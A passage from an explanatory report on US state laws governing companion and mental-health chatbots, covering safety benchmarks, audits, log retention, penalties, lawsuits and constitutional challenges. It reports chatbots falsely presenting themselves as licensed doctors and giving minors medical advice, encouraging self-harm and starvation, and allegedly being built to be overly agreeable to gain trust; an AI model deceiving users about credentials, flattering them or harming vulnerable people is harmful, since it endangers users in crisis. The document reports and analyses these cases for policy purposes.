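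These numbers are alarming for products that California and New York already regulated when the tests took place. But they don't prove that the companies broke either state's law, because the simulated users were Singaporean, and an operator that applies its crisis protocol only to people in the United States might have treated them differently. Running the same tests from both Singapore and San Francisco would show whether the chatbots respond differently by location. The exact rates are also uncertain, because GPT-5.4 graded the conversations, and the six experts who checked the method reviewed its definitions rather than the model's grades.

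Apps sold for mental health also have weak crisis features. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* scored these features in commercial AI apps out of 65. The mean score was 24.9, and the highest-scoring app, Wysa, got 40.3.

### What the benchmarks leave out

VERA-MH tries to make this kind of test repeatable. One model plays 100 different users in conversations of up to 30 turns. Ten of these users aren't at risk, which helps reveal false alarms. Another model then grades the chatbot by answering up to 35 narrow questions, such as whether the chatbot missed a sign of danger. The questions cover how it detects risk, confirms it, guides the user to human care, converses supportively and keeps to an AI's proper role.

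The grading model agreed with clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other, scoring at least 0.77 out of 1 after correcting for chance. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) notes that the clinicians all came from one organization, which may have made them agree more. Because the 100 user profiles are public, an operator could tune its chatbot to them. Keeping a private set of scripts for the final test would be safer.

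The first version of VERA-MH simulated no users under 18, although the strictest companion laws protect minors. Other researchers have simulated teenagers. According to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, most chatbots in some of these tests offered crisis resources. But when the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as a 13-year-old struggling with self-harm, a chatbot responded with harmful content 44 percent of the time.

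VERA-MH examines only the text of replies, not pop-ups, timers or any handover to a human. A companion app could therefore get a top score without showing New York's three-hour reminder. It could also score poorly on reminding users that it's AI even though a notice stays on the screen. None of these audits timed the notices or compared states. An outside auditor could do both quite cheaply with test accounts in several states, because any user can see the notices.

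Therapy laws are harder to turn into a test. *InvisibleBench* (2025) checks at 3, 12 and more than 20 turns whether a chatbot has drifted from giving general information to doing what Illinois prohibits, and disqualifies it for a single violation. Measuring drift over a conversation is sensible, but the benchmark misdescribes the Illinois act as a ban on giving diagnoses, treatment plans or dosing advice without human oversight. A chatbot could avoid all three and still offer unlicensed therapy.

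Escher and colleagues offer a better model because they built their test of legal advice from judges' reasoning. For therapy, an operator would have to start from the statutes, add regulators' decisions as they appear, and then choose its own pass mark. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) points out that California's law doesn't make clear how effective the safeguards have to be.

### Records that the laws require or reward

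State laws require or reward three main kinds of record: published crisis protocols, annual reports and policies filed in Utah. A published protocol lets anyone compare what the operator promised with what the chatbot does. California's annual report must include the operator's crisis protocols and the number of referrals it made, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) says the state will post data from the reports online. Reporting duties in Colorado and California both start on July 1, 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

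A paired-state test would provide useful evidence for all three. For example, if an operator's published protocol requires a referral after any suicidal message, dated test results can show that the chatbot gave one in each state and with each model version.

California's SB 1119 goes further for chatbots that admit minors. In its pre-release risk assessment, the operator must summarize its test results for each type of harm and cite the public benchmarks it consulted, according to the final text that CalMatters (2026) reproduces. An operator that used only public benchmarks must explain why it ran no other tests. This requirement is sensible because the public benchmarks omit so much.

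### California's independent audits

SB 1119 also requires an independent child safety audit by January 1, 2029, or before a chatbot's first public release if that is later. The operator needs a new audit every two years, and before any substantial change that its risk assessment links to a greater risk for children. The auditor must examine the operator's policies, internal controls and tests of its safeguards, and must report any material departure from the law.

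The operator then sends a summary to the attorney general within 30 business days and posts a shorter one online within 90 days. The attorney general can request the full report for cause but must keep it confidential.

The law contains two versions of the audit section. One sets rules for auditors' independence and requires the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. The other omits both requirements and applies if AB 1405, a separate law on AI auditors, takes effect by January 1, 2027. WilmerHale reports that California enacted AB 1405, so the shorter version will probably apply. The legislature presumably expected AB 1405 to cover auditors' independence.

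These audits could reveal much more than an annual count of referrals. An auditor can look at failed tests, ask why the operator released the product anyway, and check whether the people responsible for child safety had any real authority. Public summaries, if detailed enough, would also let parents and researchers compare companies.

The law still has considerable gaps. Operators with less than $500 million in revenue in the previous year are exempt until 2032, which probably excludes most companies that make only companion apps. Operators may replace their models several times a year, so two years is a long time to wait for an audit. A riskier version requires an earlier audit, but the operator assesses the risk itself, so a company that wants to release quickly has a reason to find no added risk. The law also sets no maximum failure rate. *When Compliance Is Not Safety* (Zavaleta-Monestel,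 Arguedas-Chacón et al., 2026) warns that following the required procedures doesn't guarantee that a chatbot is clinically safe. Passing an audit of policies and controls may not guarantee it either.

### What to keep and for how long

Test results show how a chatbot usually behaves, but to answer a complaint about one conversation in March, an operator needs a log from March. It can prove much of what it needs to without recording the user's words. For example, a short log entry can show that a user in New York got a reminder after three hours by listing the time, the user's state, the evidence for that location, the rule and model versions, and any notice or referral.

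Someone has to read the conversation to tell whether a reply amounted to therapy, or whether a referral came with kind words or a harmful suggestion, because that entry doesn't record it. Real conversations are also the best check on whether the operator's test scripts resemble what people write. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations under one rule and found no violation, the limit of about 1 in 1,000 would apply to actual use.

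But these may be the most private things a person has ever written, including accounts of abuse, affairs or suicide attempts. Removing names offers limited protection, because a description of someone's job, town and divorce may identify them. Even the short entry is sensitive if it records a suicide alert at 2 a.m. beside an account number.

Once a log exists, people outside the company may get it through a breach, a lawsuit or a police investigation. Companies may also disclose conversations voluntarily. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) examines this practice at major US AI companies. Users who expect their conversations to be disclosed may not mention suicidal thoughts, so the crisis protocol would not detect them.

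The best compromise is for the operator to keep the short entries for as long as a regulator or user could bring a claim, and to delete most full conversations much sooner. It could keep a small random sample of them for review, stored apart from account details, along with any conversation it needs for a complaint or must legally preserve. The operator would lose some evidence that might help it in court, but a leak would expose far fewer people.

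From July 2027, California's SB 1119 requires an operator to keep, for at least three years, records of a minor's conversations that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it. The duty applies once the operator has alerted a parent to an imminent threat, or knows that the child died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. These records could help a family find out what happened. The operator also can't delete the account while it holds them, so a 15-year-old who recovers and wants the account deleted may have to wait until adulthood.

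## Enforcement, constitutional challenges and federal preemption

If a chatbot breaks a state's rule, its operator's liability depends on who can bring a case and how the law counts violations. It also depends on whether courts uphold the law, since many of these rules restrict speech and federal officials have tried to limit state AI laws.

### Who can bring a case

| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum amount | Can users sue under it? |
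|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois therapy law | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation | $10,000 per violation | No |
| Nevada therapy law | Division of Public and Behavioral Health | $15,000 per violation | No |
| Utah mental health chatbot law | Division of Consumer Protection | $2,500 per violation | No |
| Tennessee therapy law | State officials and users, under the consumer protection act | $5,000 per violation | Yes |
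| New York companion law (2025) | Attorney general | $15,000 per day | No |
| California SB 243 | Injured users | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Yes |
| Oregon companion law | Users | $1,000 per violation | Yes |

The Tennessee figure comes from Moen, who found no right to sue in the Illinois, Nevada or Utah acts. Users in those states can still sue for negligence or a defective product, as many families already have. They could also cite an operator's violation of a state rule as evidence that it was careless.

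### One mistake, four totals

Suppose an employee mistakenly gives a chatbot the title "licensed counselor", and the app shows it at the start of every conversation for ten days. In one state, 300 people each open the chatbot twice a day on four of those days.

| What counts as a violation | Number | At Nevada's maximum | At Tennessee's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mistaken title | 1 | $15,000 | $5,000 |
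| Each user who saw it | 300 | $4.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Each user on each day | 1,200 | $18 million | $6 million |
| Each conversation | 2,400 | $36 million | $12 million |

These are maximums, and a regulator or judge would probably impose much less for an honest mistake that the operator quickly fixed. But the counting rule alone changes the Nevada total by a factor of 2,400. Georgia's companion law avoids this uncertainty by counting each affected user on each day. At $10,000 each, the total here would be up to $12 million, though only for knowing violations.

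New York instead penalizes operators by the day. If an operator's three-hour reminders failed for ten days, the maximum penalty would apparently be $150,000, whether the failure affected 300 people or 300,000. That amount is serious for a startup but trivial for a large company.

### The cases so far

Illinois and Nevada appear not to have announced any penalties under their therapy laws by early December 2026. The laws have still had an effect, since Ash left Illinois within days of the governor's signature. Operators have no ruling on how either state counts violations, or on whether "improve" in the Illinois act covers a general-purpose assistant.

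States have instead used older laws against the largest services. Kentucky sued Character.AI's parent company and its two founders in January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot. The complaint has five counts and seeks $2,000 per willful violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026). Kentucky alleges that the company marketed the service as safe for young people while exposing them to sexual content and self-harm material. It also alleges that characters labeled as psychologists and therapists gave minors mental health advice.

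A newly unredacted version of the complaint describes conversations from 2025, including one in which a chatbot called a user a "whale" and told them to starve. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) could not reproduce this behavior, but Character.AI had added safeguards by then. As of December, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the allegations.

Pennsylvania filed its unlicensed-practice case over the character "Emilie" on May 1. In its *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the Pennsylvania Department of State argues that the company practices medicine by letting a character present itself as a licensed doctor. Emilie told the state's investigator that assessing whether medication could help was "within my remit as a Doctor". Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

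Pennsylvania wants a court order to stop Character.AI's characters from falsely claiming to be licensed. The state's medical licensing law doesn't require proof of harm, so the case is much easier to bring than one about a death, where the plaintiff has to show what caused it. The harder question is whether a company practices medicine when a character on its service lies about a license. Character.AI can respond that its characters are fictional and that users create them.

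Character.AI has since filed for bankruptcy, which usually pauses lawsuits. Federal law still lets governments continue cases that enforce their regulatory powers, but they generally can't collect penalties outside the bankruptcy process. Forty attorneys general asked on October 14 for protections in any sale of the company. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) warns that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on minors. A buyer could also acquire users' private conversations about their mental health.

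Eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI on the same day. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they seek changes to the product, civil penalties and damages. Some demands go beyond mental health and would restrict OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless it can show that the AI is aligned with human values.

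These cases are at an early stage. They followed Meta's agreement to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). A settlement near that size would far exceed most penalties under the new chatbot laws, so general consumer protection law may be the bigger risk for a large operator.

### Talk therapy as speech

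Under the First Amendment, courts usually apply strict scrutiny to state laws that restrict speech because of its content. The state must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and few laws pass. Intermediate scrutiny is easier to satisfy because it requires only an important interest and a law that doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary.

Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's replies count as speech. In May 2025, the judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* declined to hold that they do at that early stage of the case. An operator could argue that the replies express its own choices about the product, or that users have a right to receive them. If courts reject both arguments, most free-speech objections to these laws fail.

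The U.S. Supreme Court case *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) concerned Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor in Colorado who offers only talk therapy. Colorado barred counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but let them support a minor's gender transition. Lower courts had treated the ban as a rule about professional conduct and applied a very lenient test.

The justices reversed, 8 to 1. They held that Chiles's therapy is speech even if the state calls it treatment, and that Colorado had favored one viewpoint over another. They sent the case back to the lower courts to apply a stricter test.

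The decision leaves room for laws against fraud and laws that require businesses to disclose "factual, noncontroversial information" in commercial speech. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, added that a law restricting therapists' speech without favoring a viewpoint would raise a "different and more difficult question". Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, arguing that states have long regulated medical treatment and keep that power when the treatment consists of words.

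### Two rulings on one counselor

Elizabeth Brokamp, a counselor licensed in Virginia, has challenged licensing requirements in New York and Washington, D.C., so that she can treat clients there by video. She lost the New York case and won the D.C. case.

In *Brokamp v. James* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that New York's licensing requirement for mental health counselors applies to speech with a therapeutic purpose, about a mental disorder or problem, in a professional setting, regardless of what the counselor says. The court upheld the requirement under intermediate scrutiny, citing the legislature's findings about harm from unqualified counselors. It later used the same reasoning to let New York restrict a nonprofit that wanted to coach people in debt, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Allows NY AG To Curb Nonprofit's Debtor Coaching*.

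The second ruling, *Brokamp v. District of Columbia* (2026), came from a federal trial court in Washington, D.C., three months after *Chiles*. The judge assumed that intermediate scrutiny applied and still ruled for Brokamp. The city had no evidence that unlicensed counselors were harming people there, and it could have recognized her Virginia license.

This ruling covers only Brokamp and doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but NASW's *Federal Court Applies Chiles v. Salazar to Teletherapy Licensing Challenge* raises the concern that treating therapy mainly as speech could weaken states' power to set professional standards. NASW has a stake in this because it represents social workers, whose licenses depend on that power. The concern is still reasonable, because incompetent therapy can seriously harm a suicidal person even when it consists only of conversation.

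### Would a ban on AI therapy survive?

Illinois could argue that its act favors no viewpoint, because it forbids unlicensed AI therapy whether the chatbot tells a user to leave a marriage or save it. Under *Brokamp v. James*, a court might treat the act as a content-neutral rule about who may provide a service, and uphold it on evidence such as the dangerous replies that Moore and colleagues found.

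An operator could respond with three arguments. Illinois's law restricts more speech than New York's because it covers any service to "improve" mental health, while New York's definition requires a disorder or problem. Brokamp could also get a New York license by filing paperwork and paying a fee, but a chatbot cannot qualify in Illinois however much it is tested. Finally, Utah's conditions on privacy, disclosure and safety look like a less restrictive alternative to Illinois's law.

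Illinois may not be able to rely much on history either. In *MacDonald*, an appeals court upheld New Jersey's licensing of doctors based on a tradition well over a century old. But the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Chiles* that the first state law licensing counselors apparently dates from 1976. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicts that the decision will make medical rules harder to defend as limits on professional speech.

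The outcome could depend on who sues. A company with a supervised product and trial results like Therabot's would be a much stronger plaintiff than an entertainment service with an untested chatbot presented as a psychologist. Illinois's limits on how licensed therapists use AI may also be easier to defend in court than its ban on companies offering AI therapy, because a rule against delegating a diagnosis to software does not restrict what therapists say.

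### False credentials and compelled notices

A ban on false credentials is much easier to defend. A company that tells customers its chatbot is a licensed psychologist is making a false claim to sell a service, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. Brokamp didn't challenge the District's separate rule on who may use the title "licensed professional counselor".

Fiction is the difficult case. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals because falsity alone doesn't remove constitutional protection. A user who knowingly starts a comedy scene with an incompetent psychiatrist isn't deceived. Nevada's rule on titles has no exception for fiction, so it could be unconstitutional when applied to that scene and still be valid against a character that gives a worried user a fake license number.

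States can also require many factual notices, such as "This chatbot is AI, not a human", which is true and hardly controversial. A company could still argue that a conversation isn't commercial speech, or that hourly reminders are too burdensome. It would probably have more success challenging the hourly reminders than a notice at the start of a conversation.

Warnings about harm are more vulnerable because people disagree about the evidence. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, is challenging a Minnesota law that requires warning labels (NetChoice, 2026). In its complaint, NetChoice cites *Chiles* and notes that a court has blocked a similar Colorado rule, although Colorado has appealed. California's required statement that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors falls between a fact and a warning, and the word "may" makes it easier to defend.

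A court might apply strict scrutiny to New York's newest restrictions for minors, because a ban on flattery or personal opinions controls what the chatbot says. The state has a strong interest in protecting children, and in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornography under intermediate scrutiny. But that case involved sexual material that minors have no right to see, and most chatbot conversations contain no such material.

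### Rules that affect business in other states

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have inferred from this power that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily, even where Congress has not legislated.

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes it difficult for chatbot operators to argue that a state law is invalid because of its effects in other states. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, wherever farmers raised them. Nearly all of the pork eaten in California comes from other states, so the law forced farmers across the country to choose between rebuilding their barns and giving up a large market. The Supreme Court rejected the producers' challenge because the law treated Californian and out-of-state farmers alike and its effects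 elsewhere didn't make it invalid. The justices disagreed about how courts should weigh a law's burdens against its benefits.

Illinois's therapy law similarly applies to companies wherever they are based. An operator may argue that the law forces it to redesign its product nationwide, but Illinois can reply that the operator could block or change the feature only in Illinois. Better location technology weakens the operator's constitutional case, because if a company can reliably identify users in Illinois, applying the Illinois rule nationwide is its own business decision.

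The argument is stronger when a state regulates conversations that take place entirely outside its borders, as California's SB 243 would if read literally. *Ross* didn't approve a law like that, but a court would probably avoid the problem by reading SB 243 to protect only users in California.

### What the president's order could do

Federal law overrides state law when Congress says so, when a company can't obey both, when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do, or when federal rules leave no room for state ones. Each of these grounds requires a federal statute, or a regulation that a statute authorizes. An executive order mainly directs federal agencies, so the president can't use one to repeal the Illinois act.

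President Trump's order of December 11, 2025 tried to put pressure on states in several ways. It told:

- the Justice Department to create a task force to sue over state AI laws
- the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome, and to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them
- the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard
- the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that make AI alter truthful answers
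- White House advisers to propose legislation that would preempt conflicting state laws

The order said that the proposed legislation should not preempt state child safety laws. It didn't make the same exception for the task force, so the Justice Department could in theory sue over a state law on minors' use of companion chatbots. The department would still need a legal ground, such as the First Amendment or the commerce clause, and would face the same difficulties as a private company challenging the law.

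The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026. In April it joined a suit by the AI company xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by automated systems. That law has little to do with chatbots. In March, the White House published its recommendations for legislation, which again allowed for state laws that protect children.

Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported in June that Illinois and other states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warnings. California's SB 1119 and New York's second companion law came later. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, so party loyalty doesn't explain much of the states' action.

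### What Congress could change

Unlike the president, Congress has the power to preempt state laws, but it has been reluctant to use it. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act would leave state rules in place.

The KIDS Act, the House-passed bill on minors, is more directly relevant. For operators, its clause on state law matters as much as its rules for chatbots. Suppose a federal law required a reminder every three hours. Washington State could keep its hourly reminder if the federal law overrode only conflicting state laws, because an operator can comply with both, but not if it overrode every state law on the same subject.

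Neither version would necessarily affect the Illinois therapy law, because a statute about minors and companion chatbots might leave rules on adult therapy unchanged. A company could then have one national rule for reminders but still face the same disagreement over whether it can offer its main product.

### Would federal clearance override a state ban?

The Food and Drug Administration regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease. The agency's guidance, updated in January 2026, excludes low-risk products for general wellness, such as stress management. A company can therefore avoid federal review by promising to help with stress, but not if it promises to treat depression.

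In November 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked outside experts how it should evaluate generative AI devices for mental health. It had not yet authorized any. Earlier digital treatments, such as the depression app Rejoyn, take patients through a fixed program and don't generate new replies.

Even a successful application might not help in Illinois. Federal law bars states from imposing safety requirements on a device that differ from federal ones or add to them. The effect depends on how the device reached the market:

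| Federal route | What the agency decides | Likely effect on state law |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance | The device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale | Usually none, under *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) |
| De novo classification | A new type of device is safe enough with certain controls | Unsettled |
| Premarket approval | Detailed evidence shows that this device is safe and effective | Overrides many state safety requirements, under *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) |

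A therapy chatbot would probably take the de novo route, because no similar device is on sale to compare it with.

Illinois could also argue that its act regulates who may practice therapy, which federal device law generally leaves to the states. Courts have disagreed about whether states can restrict drugs the FDA has approved. In 2014, a federal judge blocked Massachusetts from banning an approved opioid, but in 2025 an appeals court let West Virginia restrict an approved abortion drug. So FDA clearance alone probably wouldn't override the Illinois ban, and even full approval might not.

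A state can avoid the dispute by exempting certain regulated devices, as California's SB 1119 does, and keeping its rule for all other products.

### One national standard or fifty experiments

The case for a national standard is strongest where differences between state rules accomplish little. It's hard to see why a suicidal user in Oregon needs a different crisis protocol from one in Georgia, or what anyone gains when five states require companies to report referral counts in different places. Under a single rule, users would also have the same protection even if a chatbot misidentified their state, and small companies could spend less on lawyers.

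However, a national standard could be weak. Large companies would have to persuade only one legislature, and Congress might take years to fix a mistake or respond to a new kind of product. States passed most of their chatbot laws within two years of the first widely reported deaths, while Congress passed none. A federal minimum that lets states add protections would address these concerns, but it would preserve much of the variation among state laws.

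Supporters of state laws often cite Justice Louis Brandeis's 1932 idea that a state can serve as a laboratory and try a policy without risk to the rest of the country. Mental health chatbots seem well suited to such experiments, since Illinois prohibits AI therapy, Utah permits it with conditions, and nobody yet knows which approach leaves people better off.

But different state laws work as an experiment only if someone measures the results. Neither Illinois nor Utah requires a comparison of suicide attempts, access to care or symptoms before and after its law. Such a comparison would also be hard to interpret, because some people in Illinois would have switched to a general-purpose assistant and others would appear to be in another state. The annual reports that companion chatbot laws require won't provide the missing data, because they count referrals but don't track what happened to the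 people who received them.

Congress could set common definitions, a standard notice and one format for crisis reports, while leaving the decision on AI therapy to the states for now. The common rules would remove much of the compliance costs that help nobody. Congress could also fund a study that follows users in Illinois and Utah over several years.
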